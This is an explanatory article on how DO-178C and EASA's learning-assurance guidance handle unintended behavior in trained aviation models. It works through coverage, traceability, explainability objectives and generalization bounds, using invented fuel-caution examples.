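# How aviation machine learning guidance treats unintended behavior of trained models

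## How does DO-178C guard against unintended function, and what fails when the software is learned?

Software on a civil aircraft must do what its requirements call for, and the authorities that approve it also want confidence that it does nothing more. Engineers call any additional behavior unintended function, or unintended behavior. Developers of conventional airborne software build that confidence by following a standard called DO-178C. They trace each piece of code to a requirement and measure which code their tests execute. Both methods depend on a programmer having written the code for a reason. A neural network gets its behavior from training on examples, so the same methods reveal very little about what else it may do. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and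 EUROCAE have all considered what developers should show instead.

RTCA, an American standards body, published DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, in December 2011. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, issued the same text as ED-12C. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, traces the series back to 1982 and dates regulators' recognition of DO-178C to 2013. The document is a means of compliance, which is a method that an authority accepts for showing that a rule is met, and is not itself law. It sets objectives and describes activities that would satisfy them, but a developer may propose other activities, subject to the authority's agreement.

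According to Section 6.1 of DO-178C, the purpose of verification is to ensure that the executable program satisfies the software requirements and provides "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality". The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), written for the agency's engineers, notes that the 2011 revision explicitly tied this absence to the program satisfying its requirements. The standard requires confidence rather than proof, and how much confidence depends on what a failure could do to the aircraft.

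### How a safety assessment sets the level

Before anyone writes the software, safety engineers list the aircraft's functions, the ways each can fail, and the consequences. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) lists unintended function, along with malfunction and loss of function, among the kinds of failure this hazard analysis must consider. The worst consequence the software could contribute to then determines its assurance level, from A to E, which sets how rigorously it must be developed.

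*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives a notional hazard analysis in which one aircraft carries software at several levels. An erroneous pitch angle is catastrophic, so the function that provides the aircraft's attitude gets level A and a permitted failure probability of one in a billion per approach. An erroneous latitude is hazardous, which means level B and a limit of one in ten million. Failure to detect a runway is major, which means level C and a limit of one in ten thousand. In this design, the runway detector is the machine learning component. It does not operate the controls, and conventional subsystems bound and monitor its output.

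The table lists the five levels, and its last column gives the structural coverage that applies at each. Structural coverage measures which parts of the code the tests executed.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: prevents continued safe flight and landing | Modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, possibly fatal injuries to a few occupants | Decision coverage |
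| C | Major: significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | Statement coverage |
| D | Minor: slight loss of safety margin or rise in workload | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None (no objectives apply) |

DO-178C contains no method for identifying the requirements needed for safety; a separate safety assessment does that. *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* (Holloway, 2012) reconstructs the standard's implicit argument that if the requirements include everything necessary for safety, then software that meets them is safe enough, and the developer need only show correctness. But software can meet every requirement and still have an unintended function that is harmful, so the developer must also look for behavior that the requirements do not cover.

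### From requirements to code and back

Developers start with the system requirements assigned to software and use them to write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. They refine these into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write source code from them directly. A compiler and a linker then turn the source code into the executable program.

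Refining requirements always adds detail, some of which goes beyond anything in the level above. DO-178C allows this if the developer declares the addition as a derived requirement, explains the reason for it, and passes it to the people responsible for system safety. Developers can therefore add new behavior late in the design, and the rule is meant to ensure that this behavior gets a safety review.

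Traceability means that developers record the links between requirements and code in both directions. Tracing down from a requirement shows that some code implements it. Tracing up from the code helps find unintended function, because a routine with no link to a requirement is one that nobody asked for. The links also extend to the test cases and their results. According to the FAA comparison, the previous revision obscured the two-way principle, but assessors had always checked both directions, and DO-178C made the trace data a separate item for them to examine.

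Testers write tests from the requirements. The tests cover both normal and abnormal inputs, and the requirements must specify a response to the abnormal ones too. Where the software level calls for independent verification, the person who coded a low-level requirement may not write the tests for it, because a programmer who misread the requirement would probably misread it again in the test.

Structural coverage analysis comes after the tests, and Holloway stresses that it is not a form of testing. An instrumented run of the requirements-based tests records which parts of the code they execute. If the tests reach the coverage prescribed for the software's level, the developer writes no more of them. If they fall short, the code contains parts that testers had no reason to exercise based on the requirements. DO-178C places this step in the verification of verification, the final check that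 the testing was adequate.

Each of the three measures is stricter than the last. Statement coverage means that every statement ran at least once. Decision coverage adds that every decision came out both true and false, and that the tests used every entry and exit point. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) adds that each condition in a decision has been shown to affect the outcome independently. If a decision is true when the wheels are on the ground and the speed is below 60 knots, three tests are enough, one with both conditions true and two in which a different condition is false. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations of true and false, but MC/DC can need as few as eleven tests. Holloway reports that the committee, drawing on experience from three aircraft programs, arrived at MC/DC as a compromise because it wanted all the logic of level A software explored but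 recognized that trying every combination was impractical.

Structural coverage analysis is effective largely because any test a developer uses to reach coverage must trace to a requirement. Otherwise, a developer who found an unexecuted routine could write a test that merely calls it, record the routine as covered, and learn nothing about why it was there. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski, whose company verifies avionics software, says that besides being sufficient and correct, the code must be necessary for the behavior that the requirements describe.

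### What a developer does with unreached code

When the analysis turns up code that no test reached, the developer has to find out why, and the remedy depends on the answer.

If a requirement covers the code but the testers overlooked a case, they add the missing test. If the code does something useful that no requirement describes, the developer corrects the requirements, informs the safety engineers if the new requirement is derived, and tests the code against it.

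Extraneous code is code that no system or software requirement accounts for, and developers normally remove it. Dead code is extraneous code left by a design error. DO-178C introduced the broader term "extraneous code", and FAA engineers must check that a developer has put unreached code in the proper category.

Deactivated code, by contrast, has requirements, and the developer includes it on purpose. Typical examples are a ground maintenance routine and an option that only some operators buy. If no current configuration uses the code, the developer must show that it cannot run by accident. If the code runs in certain approved configurations, the developer tests it in those configurations. According to the FAA comparison, deactivated code must itself comply with the standard. Under the previous revision, some developers had assured only the mechanism that switched the code off.

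### An unexplained branch

An invented routine shows the method at work. It lights a caution when fuel is low, and it has two requirements. Below 500 kg of fuel the caution must be on, and at 500 kg or above it must be off. The programmer delivers six statements:

```
caution = OFF
if fuel_kg < 500:
    caution = ON
if outside_temp_c < -40:
    caution = OFF
return caution
```

A tester working from the two requirements tries 0, 499, 500 and 800 kg. Neither requirement mentions temperature, so the tester leaves it at the test bench's 15 °C. All four tests pass. The coverage tool then reports that five of the six statements ran and that the second `caution = OFF` did not.

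The developer finds no requirement that explains the line. It may be left over from another aircraft whose fuel sensor misbehaved in the cold, in which case it is extraneous and must be removed. If the sensor on this aircraft has the same fault, the behavior needs a requirement, which the safety engineers will want to examine closely. Air at cruising altitude is commonly colder than −40 °C, so on a long flight the routine would turn off the low-fuel caution just when the crew needed it, even though every test based on the requirements had passed.

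Even here, the analysis could have missed the fault. If the tester had happened to run the 800 kg case at −50 °C, the cold branch would have executed, the caution would have been off as required, and the tests would have reached full statement and decision coverage. MC/DC would have added nothing, since each decision contains a single condition. The fault appears only when low fuel and cold air coincide. Coverage shows that the tests reached the code, but only traceability would then have shown that no requirement called for the cold branch. Each method can catch what the other misses, so there is good reason to worry about a technology that weakens both.

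Protection is weaker at level D, where DO-178C requires no structural coverage and has dropped the objectives for low-level requirements and source code. A stray branch could remain in level D software unless a test of the high-level requirements happened to trigger it.

### Software that learns from examples

Supervised learning begins with labeled examples, each pairing an input with the correct output. For a runway detector, the input is a camera image and the label marks where the runway is. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper from a French working group of aircraft, rail and car manufacturers, writes the examples as pairs (x, u) and the model as a function h with parameters θ. The parameters are adjustable numbers, called weights and biases in a neural network. The network computes its output by multiplying, adding and applying a simple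 fixed function, layer after layer.

Training is a search for good parameter values. An algorithm measures the model's error on each example with a loss function L and adjusts θ to make the average small. For N examples the average is

(1/N) · Σ L(h(xᵢ; θ), uᵢ), summed over i = 1 to N.

The training loss is a sum over the training examples, so it contains no term for any other input. The model's behavior on other inputs is a by-product of fitting those examples. According to Delseny and colleagues, the main difference from conventional software is that data, rather than instructions, determine a learned component's behavior.

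Engineers split their data into three sets. The algorithm fits the parameters to the training set. Developers use the validation set to choose among designs and settings, such as the number of layers, and alternate between training and validation until they are satisfied. (In aviation, "validation" ordinarily means something unrelated, checking that the requirements are the right ones.) They use the test set for a final measurement on examples not used in development. Durand and colleagues recommend that a quality or certification team hold the test set and that developers never see it, so that a good score reflects performance on new data rather than a close fit to familiar data. After training, engineers freeze the parameters to produce the trained model, then convert it into the inference model, which is the software or hardware that flies.

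### The same caution as a network

Suppose that a developer trains a small network to operate the low-fuel caution. Its input x has two components, fuel in hundreds of kilograms and outside temperature in tens of degrees Celsius. It has two hidden units and produces one score, and a positive score lights the caution. The code has three statements:

```
hidden = max(0, W1 * x + b1)
score = w2 * hidden + b2
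return score
```

Suppose also that training produces values that make the first hidden unit max(0, 5 − fuel), the second max(0, −4 − temperature), and the score the first unit minus three times the second. The tester tries 300 kg at 15 °C, and this one input executes every statement. The first unit is 2, the second is 0 and the score is 2, so the caution lights, as it should.

The stricter coverage measures require only one more test. If the programmer writes the `max` operation as a branch in a loop over the hidden units, this one run covers both outcomes of the branch, because the first unit is positive and the second is not. The second test, with plenty of fuel, covers the other outcome of the comparison of the score with zero, which is outside the network. A developer could therefore report the coverage that level A requires after two tests, and the four original tests also pass.

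At 300 kg and −50 °C, however, the second unit comes to 1 and the score to 2 − 3 = −1, so the caution stays off. The network contains the same fault as the handwritten routine, but the coverage report shows no unexecuted line that would reveal it. The fault is in the number −3, which is used in the calculation on every run, whether or not it does any harm.

This can happen without a programming mistake. Aircraft in cruise usually carry plenty of fuel, so the recorded flights might include no case that was both cold and low on fuel. In that case, the correct answer on every cold record is "off", and the network gives it. A network with 0 in place of −3 would also classify all the records correctly, so the records provide no reason to prefer the harmless version. Test data from the same flights would have the same gap, so the faulty network would score perfectly on them.

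### Why tracing and code coverage fail for networks

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel explain in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) that the DO-178C measures suit algorithms whose behavior depends on control flow, meaning which branch runs when. A network has very simple control flow, and its behavior depends on arrays of weights. They cite a 2017 experiment by Pei and colleagues in which one randomly chosen input executed all of a network's code. They conclude that a developer can achieve the coverage objectives for a learned model, but that the result is not representative. This is arguably worse than an objective nobody can meet, because the paperwork would look complete. Researchers have proposed replacing the code measures with ones designed for networks, but Dmitriev and colleagues judged in 2022 that such methods were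 often in their infancy.

Traceability fails more obviously. The toy model has nine parameters so that a reader can see what each one does. A working model often has millions, and Durand and colleagues point out that different inputs use different subsets of them, so nobody can trace a single parameter's effect on the output. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a learned model cannot meet the traceability objectives, but argue that a network can still satisfy level D, where the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply. The remedies for unreached code also fail, because a developer can delete a stray branch without changing the rest of the routine, whereas changing one weight in a large network may alter its output for inputs unrelated to the fault.

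Requirements, at the top of the chain, are also hard to write in full for a learned function. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, uses runway detection as an example. No text can describe every way a runway may look under every combination of weather, light and sensor error, so developers collect images, perhaps millions of them, and rely on them to complete the specification. This makes it less clear what counts as unintended function. In ordinary code, a reviewer can check a branch against a written requirement and see that it does not belong. If the requirement is only "detect the runway" and images supply the rest, it is much harder to decide whether an odd output on an unusual image breaks the requirement or falls outside it.

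DO-178C has provisions for behavior determined by data. It treats configuration tables and databases as parameter data items, which a developer can in some circumstances verify separately from the program. Dmitriev and colleagues reject treating a file of weights this way, because the developer would have to verify all the behavior that results from the file's contents. That is practical for a small set of simple parameters but, in their judgment, impossible for a large network that no one can interpret.

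The standard also lists exhaustive input testing as an alternative method. This would reveal any unintended function in a component with a few coarse inputs, such as the fuel caution, because a tester could try every combination of fuel and temperature. It is infeasible for a component that takes camera images. Even a grayscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256 to the power of 10,000 possible values.

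Vidot and colleagues conclude that learning can introduce behavior that the usual activities neither measure nor prevent, so a developer who relies on those activities cannot guarantee its absence. They also point to methods that limit such behavior or formally check for some of it. The causes they name include biased data, wrong labels and an inadequate learning process, none of which a reviewer would find by reading source code. Durand and colleagues observe that a developer would have to trace the training data to a requirement before tracing a learned parameter to it. EASA has likewise shifted its attention toward the data and the training process, an approach it calls learning assurance.

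## Which objectives did EASA put in its place?

EASA began work on learning assurance with outside engineers in 2019 and published its most complete finished set of objectives in March 2024. None of the learning assurance objectives in that set requires a developer to show directly that a trained model has no unintended behavior. EASA expects confidence on that point to come from a final check that all the other work was complete, supported in part by methods that explain what the model does.

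### From roadmap to concept paper

EASA published its first AI roadmap in February 2020. According to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the agency planned to develop guidelines first, then use them to write regulations and acceptable means of compliance, and later adapt both to fully autonomous operations.

By then EASA was already working with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up building flight control software around neural networks. The partners spent ten months on the problem, using a visual landing guidance system as their example, and published the first CoDANN report in March 2020. Its most lasting idea was a W-shaped development cycle. In announcing the report, EASA called it "a first major step" in defining learning assurance and predicted that the W would be "a key enabler" for certifying machine learning. Daedalean had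 a commercial interest in that outcome because it hoped to certify its own autopilot.

A second project ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and covered what the first had left out: how to move a model from the training computer to aircraft hardware, how to explain its outputs, and how to fit it into a safety assessment. The partners' example this time was a camera system that detects other aircraft. Cima and colleagues report that by the end, the partners had investigated every step of the W-shaped process.

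EASA turned this research into a concept paper. Issue 1 (December 2021) covers "Level 1" applications, in which the AI assists a person who makes the decisions. Issue 2 (March 2024) adds "Level 2" applications, in which the system may act automatically while a person oversees and can override it. In Issue 2, EASA warns that the document is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance" and that some objectives may be ahead of the technology. The agency also says it will at first keep learned components out of the most critical functions. It can still apply the material to a particular project through a Certification Review Item, a document it uses to set conditions for certification.

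Each objective states in one sentence what the applicant, the company seeking approval, should do. EASA supplements many objectives with an "anticipated means of compliance", which describes the evidence it expects to accept. These additions contain most of the detail, and EASA intends to revise them as research and industry standards progress.

EASA groups the objectives into four building blocks. The first, trustworthiness analysis, covers safety, security and ethics. The second, AI assurance, contains the learning assurance objectives and the explanations that engineers need. The third covers human factors. The fourth, safety risk mitigation, is a fallback for handling the remaining risk, because developers "may not always be able to open the 'AI black box'".

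EASA worded the problem slightly differently in the two issues. In Issue 1, it listed "pertinent guarantees on robustness and on absence of 'unintended function'" among its challenges. The corresponding item in Issue 2 is "Ensuring robustness and absence of 'unintended behaviour'". "Behaviour" is probably the better word for a network, since "function" suggests a separate routine. "Ensuring" is still ambitious, but EASA uses it in the introduction and words the objectives themselves, seventy pages later, more cautiously.

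### What learning assurance means

In Issue 2, EASA defines learning assurance as all the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The developer must correct them well enough for the component to meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, and to be sufficiently able to generalize and withstand adverse conditions. EASA adapted this definition from the industry's standard definition of development assurance, which concerns errors in requirements, design and implementation.

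The definition concerns only what the component should do. If the requirements for a runway detector covered only images that contain a runway, the detector could meet all of them, perform well on new images of runways, and still report a runway when the camera pointed at a straight stretch of highway. The required properties could rule this out only if the developer had thought of highways, or at least of images without runways.

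### The W, step by step

Engineers draw the conventional development cycle as a V. They work down the left side from system requirements to finished components, then up the right side, verifying the components and finally the system. The W-shaped cycle has two valleys because a developer in effect builds a learned component twice, first as the trained model and then as the inference model. EASA draws a dotted line across the W, with ordinary development assurance above it and processes adapted to learning below it.

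The developer of a runway detector would start at the top left, with requirements for what EASA calls the AI/ML constituent, the bounded set of hardware and software that contains the model and processes its inputs and outputs. Besides the usual safety and functional requirements, the developer defines the operational design domain (ODD), the ranges and combinations of operating conditions for which the constituent is designed. For a camera, these might include altitude, weather, time of day, image brightness and blur from vibration. The developer also writes requirements for the data, including how accurate they must be, how they should be labeled, and how fully they must represent the ODD.

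EASA kept DO-178C's rule that the developer must pass derived requirements to the people responsible for the safety assessment. These requirements can arise from choices during data preparation, training or implementation, such as which operational design domain (ODD) parameters or model architecture to use.

The next step is data management, in which the developer collects, labels and cleans the images and divides them into training, validation and test sets. For safety-related applications, the test set must not share any data points with the other two. The developer must be able to trace each set back to its source through every intermediate version and reproduce each operation performed on the data.

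Before training, the developer records the model's architecture, learning algorithm, and loss function, along with the acceptable levels of error and robustness. The developer must also provide a generalization bound, a probabilistic limit on how far the model's error in operation can exceed its error in development. The system must not be able to keep learning in service, because EASA does not currently accept systems that can.

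The developer then trains and selects a model, and verifying that model completes the first half of the W. The developer measures its performance on the test set, tests it against the requirements, and checks that it still works under small disturbances and adverse conditions. If the developer changes the data or the training settings because of the results, the test set may no longer count as unseen, and the developer may have to assemble a new one.

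The second half begins when the developer freezes the model. The developer removes gradients and other elements used only in training, makes the weights constants, and may adapt the arithmetic to the aircraft's processor. Turning the result into software is a conventional task, for which EASA points to AMC 20-115D, which recognizes DO-178C. Structural coverage therefore still applies to the code that runs the network, but the fuel-caution example showed that two tests may be enough to satisfy it.

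The developer now repeats much of the earlier verification on the inference model, using the same test set, and explains any differences. Requirements-based tests of the constituent follow in two environments, one on the target hardware and the other inside its subsystem, with representative connections to the sensors and other equipment. EASA adds one more step before engineers verify the requirements of the whole system by ordinary methods.

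### The verification of verification

The first CoDANN report called this step "data verification". Cima and colleagues note that by 2021 EASA had renamed it "independent data and learning verification", and they describe it as a way to ensure that developers had used the data correctly and that the data matched the requirements. In Issue 2, EASA calls it "data and learning verification of verification", which gives it the same place as structural coverage analysis in DO-178C.

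EASA addresses unintended behavior most directly in Section C.3.1.9 of Issue 2. It writes that the step described there "supports the confidence in the absence of unintended behaviour" in the model and the constituent. In a note, EASA adds that explainability also reinforces the absence of unintended function.

DO-178C requires confidence, but this EASA step offers only support for it. The more serious limitation is that the applicant verifies only that developers have performed all the data management and learning activities, including the necessary coverage. If those activities could never have exposed a certain behavior, confirming that they are complete adds no information about it. The step can reveal something new only if the coverage requirements make developers run tests that nobody had run before.

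The step has three objectives. Under DM-08, the applicant confirms that the ODD and the data sets were appropriate. EASA expects the applicant to check that the developer identified the input space correctly, reassess the ODD, compare the data with the data requirements, and verify that the test set covers the whole ODD with the necessary completeness and representativeness. Reassessing the ODD is probably the most valuable of these checks. If the developer of the fuel caution had left temperature out of the ODD, a test set could cover every condition in the ODD and still contain no cold flights.

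Under Objective LM-16, the applicant confirms that verification of the trained model is complete. The applicant checks that the test procedures were correct, that the results were correct or the discrepancies justified, and that some verification method covers every requirement. DO-178C has very similar checks but also requires structural coverage. EASA instead asks for coverage of operating conditions. The performance evaluation must cover all pairs of ODD parameters, and the stability checks, which test whether output stays steady under small expected disturbances, must cover the entire ODD.

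IMP-12 applies the same list, except the item on stability, to the finished constituent. EASA repeats its introduction to LM-16 word for word, so the text still refers to the trained model. This looks like an editing slip, but the objective is clear enough.

Testing combinations of two parameters could have caught the fault in the fuel-caution network, because the fault appears when low fuel and extreme cold occur together. The developer would have needed to include temperature in the ODD and test its coldest range with little fuel on board. These tests could still miss a fault that depends on three conditions at once.

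A deeper difference from coverage of code is that analysis of ODD coverage starts from a list of conditions that the developer wrote, so an engineer can find only the listed conditions that the tests missed. With structural coverage, the engineer starts from the program and may discover a line of code that nobody had thought about. Neither LM-16 nor IMP-12 requires anyone to start from the model and account for what is in it.

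### The explainability objectives

The explainability objectives come closest to starting from the model. EASA uses "explainability" to mean the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results. A pilot needs a little of this information at the right moment. Engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need much more, and objectives EXP-02 and EXP-03 are for them.

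The applicant first identifies everyone, other than the end users, who needs explanations. EXP-02 then requires the applicant to characterize what each group needs to support development and learning assurance. EASA expects these needs to serve at least three goals: a stronger link between input and output, detection of any bias left in the model, and the "absence of unintended behaviours". Under EXP-03, the applicant identifies and documents methods that meet these needs by explaining the model as a whole, its individual outputs or both.

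EASA refers to the second CoDANN report for suitable methods. With a convolutional network, the usual kind for camera images, engineers can visualize the patterns a filter responds to, or search for the inputs that most strongly activate part of the network. They can also make a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influenced a particular output.

Suppose a runway detector has performed perfectly in testing, but saliency maps show that it responds mainly to the approach lights. The detector then depends on something that isn't in its requirements, and it may fail at an airfield without such lights. If every airfield in the test set had them, testing could not have revealed the problem. Like finding an unexplained branch in a program, this discovery would come from examining the implementation rather than checking a list of expected conditions.

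But explanation methods have no clear stopping point. Structural coverage analysis produces a list of executed and unexecuted code, and ends when the developer has dealt with every item. An engineer who has studied saliency maps for 500 images has no comparable measure of what remains. Neither EXP-02 nor EXP-03 contains a threshold. In Issue 2, EASA calls the methods "illustrative at this point in time" and the subject a key area of current research.

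EASA also treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for explainability, because it considers explanations impractical without prior confidence in the model's performance and intended behavior. Yet it also uses explainability because the W-shaped process may not make the inside of a complex model transparent enough. This reasoning is somewhat circular but still workable, because a saliency map can expose a fault regardless of how thorough the earlier tests were. But an applicant could not use explanations to make up for weak data or poor tests.

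The remaining objectives in this group are meant to limit the consequences of unintended behavior that goes unnoticed until the system is in use. EASA asks for a system that can monitor whether its inputs stay inside the ODD and whether its outputs and its confidence in them stay within specified limits. The system must also provide data that operators can use to detect deviations and investigators can use to identify any unexpected behavior that helps explain an accident.

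### How the objectives compare with DO-178C

The table pairs each DO-178C step with the nearest EASA objectives.

| DO-178C step | Nearest EASA objectives | What the substitution loses |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability between requirements and code | DA-03, which links the ODD to the conditions for the whole system, and DM-07, which covers tracing data sets to their sources | No weight has a link to a requirement, so a reviewer cannot find surplus behavior by looking for parts that lack one |
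| Requirements-based tests | LM-10 for the trained model and IMP-11 for the integrated constituent | The network has no low-level requirements to test, and no separate branches to justify letting one test represent many inputs |
| Robustness tests | LM-13 for the trained model and IMP-10 for the inference model | The tester has no readable logic to suggest which abnormal inputs might cause trouble |
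| Structural coverage | LM-16 and IMP-12, supported by DM-08 | Nothing measures which parts of the model's learned logic the tests exercised, so no unexplained part comes to light |

Requirements-based testing is the existing method that carries over best. EASA recommends it for the trained model and considers it necessary for the integrated constituent. Even so, a developer learns less from each test than with ordinary code. In the handwritten fuel routine, 300 kg and 400 kg take the same branch, so a pass at one value is good evidence about the other. In a network, nearly all inputs run through the same code, so a shared path no longer supports that inference. The developer has to rely on statistics or on mathematical analysis of the model's behavior near the tested point.

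For robustness, EASA goes further than DO-178C by asking developers to include adversarial cases, which are not based on the requirements but might disturb the expected behavior. DO-178C requires coverage tests to trace to requirements, which makes sense for exposing code without a purpose. That rule is less useful for a network, because a tester may have to search outside the requirements to find surprising behavior.

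EASA's replacement objectives weaken traceability the most. The links that EASA retains help with diagnosis. For example, an engineer who suspects that mislabeled images caused an odd result can trace the images to their source. But these links connect data to their sources and descriptions of operating conditions to each other, and do not continue through training to the model's weights.

Developers may have trouble with even these links. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into evidence about its learned component. Werner sees a key remaining challenge in defining the system's operational domain, the ODD and the networks so that they stay traceable to one another. Werner also notes that regulators have issued no guidelines on which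 tools and methods to use. Applicants must therefore persuade EASA that the methods they choose demonstrate what the objectives require.

### Unused functions in a bought-in model

If a company buys a trained model or adapts an open-source one, the model will almost certainly have surplus behavior, because the supplier had other customers and tasks in mind. In objective RU-03, EASA asks the applicant to analyze "the unused functions" of such a model and prepare to deactivate them. EASA is firmer in the accompanying text, stating that all unused functions should be deactivated. The objective also applies to a model used as the starting point for transfer learning, which means retraining an existing model on new data for a related task.

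The idea resembles DO-178C's treatment of deactivated code. Whether it works for a network depends on how the network produces its outputs. Some models have a separate output for each kind of object they recognize. If the supplier trained each output as an independent yes-or-no score, the applicant can delete an unwanted one without changing the others.

Many classifiers do not work this way. They convert the scores z for all classes into probabilities that add up to 1, using the formula

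pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), summed over all classes j.

Suppose a purchased model gives part of an image a score of 2 for runway, 1 for taxiway and 2 for road. The probability of a runway is 0.42, and if the system reports only probabilities above 0.5, it reports nothing. The applicant doesn't need to detect roads, so it deletes that output. The probabilities are now calculated over only two classes, so the probability of a runway rises to 0.73 and the system reports a runway, although the original model rated a road equally likely. Deactivating an unused function has created a behavior that the supplier never tested. EASA requires applicants to validate the effect of any change made to a model after training. This should catch such cases, but applicants will have to repeat much of the verification.

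Deleting an output also leaves the rest of the network in place. In its discussion of transfer learning, EASA explains that the early layers of a deep network can learn general features such as edges and colors, while the final layers learn task-specific ones. The early layers thus serve both wanted and unwanted functions, so an applicant cannot switch off the part that helps to recognize roads if it also helps to recognize runways.

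A general-purpose language model is harder still, because it uses the same outputs for every task. An applicant who wanted it only to summarize weather reports would find no separate output for writing poetry. The practical alternative is to restrict the model's inputs and outputs with conventional software. Developers can verify that software by established methods, but the unused abilities remain inside the model. This resembles the practice that DO-178C ended, in which developers assured only the mechanism that switches off deactivated code.

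RU-03 also covers only known functions. A supplier can list the tasks it trained a model for and perhaps others that users have discovered. Unintended behavior in the stricter sense would not be on the list, so nobody can prepare to deactivate it.

Some of the other checks are weaker for bought-in models too. EASA lets the applicant rely on the supplier's documentation for several training objectives and for EXP-03, if the documentation is good enough. When the supplier delivers a finished inference model, requirements-based testing of the trained model no longer applies, but testing of the integrated constituent still does. EASA's lists of objectives for bought-in models and for transfer learning also omit DM-08, LM-16 and IMP-12. The omission is probably unintentional, because a note elsewhere in the same chapter describes them as "systematically applicable". An applicant would still want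 EASA to confirm that they apply, since these are the objectives meant to support confidence that the model has no unintended behavior.

### The rules EASA is now writing

EASA has started to turn the framework into rules, partly because of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in August 2024 and amended the basic EU law on aviation safety. The first proposal is Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), EASA published it on November 10, 2025, and it covers detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material on AI trustworthiness.

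On its proposal page, EASA presents the specifications as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk AI and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, describes them as technology-independent requirements rather than adaptations of existing regulations. Under that approach, supporting material and industry standards would cover the methods for each kind of model.

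EASA planned to follow this proposal with a second one in 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, explains that the second is to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Comments on the first closed in March 2026. When Ryan wrote on September 10, EASA had not yet responded to them or published the second proposal.

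EASA published a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper on June 3, 2026. In its announcement, EASA (2026) invited comments until August 12 and described the document as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. The proposal extends the framework to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

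EASA's recent summaries describe its goal mostly in positive terms. A paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a September meeting of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities covers both the NPA and the proposed Issue 3. It defines AI assurance as evidence that a system "performs its intended function safely and reliably" within its declared operational domain. It does not use the phrase "unintended behaviour", although it lists "unexpected behaviour" among what authorities should ask about after a system enters service. The paper is only a four-page overview, so it is weak evidence of what the detailed texts require. It also states the underlying difficulty, which is that developers may be unable to describe learned behavior fully by passing requirements down from the system to its parts.

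An unsigned blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), summarizes the opening chapters of the proposed Issue 3. According to the post, EASA calls the operational domain and the ODD a "proxy" for traceability. The post also says EASA accepts that nobody can exhaustively verify a learning system's behavior and aims to keep the uncertainty within managed limits. If the summary is accurate, EASA's position has changed since 2021, when it was looking for guarantees.

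## Can a bound on generalization error rule out unintended behavior?

Developers need to measure uncertainty to keep it within limits, and EASA's main proposal for doing so is the generalization bound. Applicants provide this bound under objective LM-04 and verify it with the test data under LM-14. The bound cannot rule out unintended behavior because it limits a model's average error, and a model with a tiny average error can still be wrong every time on one rare kind of input. It can still help limit how often wrong outputs occur if the developer has enough data and the required failure rate is not very low.

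Numerical limits are new for airborne software. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that DO-178C deliberately avoids using failure probabilities. Safety engineers calculate them for hardware, which can break at random, and rely on rigorous development to keep mistakes out of software. Pai, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, expects authorities to require a learned component to have both an assurance level and a numerical target tied to its measured performance.

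### The gap and the two tolerances

EASA calls a model's error on its training data the in-sample error, E_in, and its expected error in operation the out-of-sample error, E_out. The generalization gap is the difference between them:

G = |E_out − E_in|

If a runway detector is wrong on 2% of its training images and would be wrong on 5% of the images it meets in service, the gap is 0.03. Nobody can measure E_out exactly, because it is an average over every input the aircraft might encounter. A generalization bound is therefore a statement of probability:

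P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

The first tolerance, ε (epsilon), is the largest gap the developer will accept. The second, δ (delta), allows for the chance that the collected data are untypical. Suppose that 100 teams each gather their own data under the same conditions and calculate a valid bound with δ = 0.05. On average, at most five of them will have data so untypical that their bound is false, and they will not be able to tell. Because δ describes the data collection, a developer who reports 95% confidence has not shown that the model works on 95% of flights.

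Such bounds also assume that the examples are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as the inputs in service. The formulas in this section do not address the separate problem of whether a data set represents those conditions.

### The bound in the concept paper

In 1971 Vapnik and Chervonenkis linked the gap to the complexity of a family of models, such as all the networks that share one architecture. Their measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. If a fuel caution separates "on" from "off" with a straight line on a chart of fuel against temperature, the family of such lines has a VC dimension of 3. Lines can produce all eight on-off labelings of three points that don't all lie on one line, but no four points allow all sixteen.

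For a VC dimension d and N training examples, EASA prints this bound:

G < √( (d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N )

The limit shrinks with more data and grows with a more complex family of models. With natural logarithms, δ = 0.05 and a target gap of 0.01, even the straight-line caution needs about 405,000 examples.

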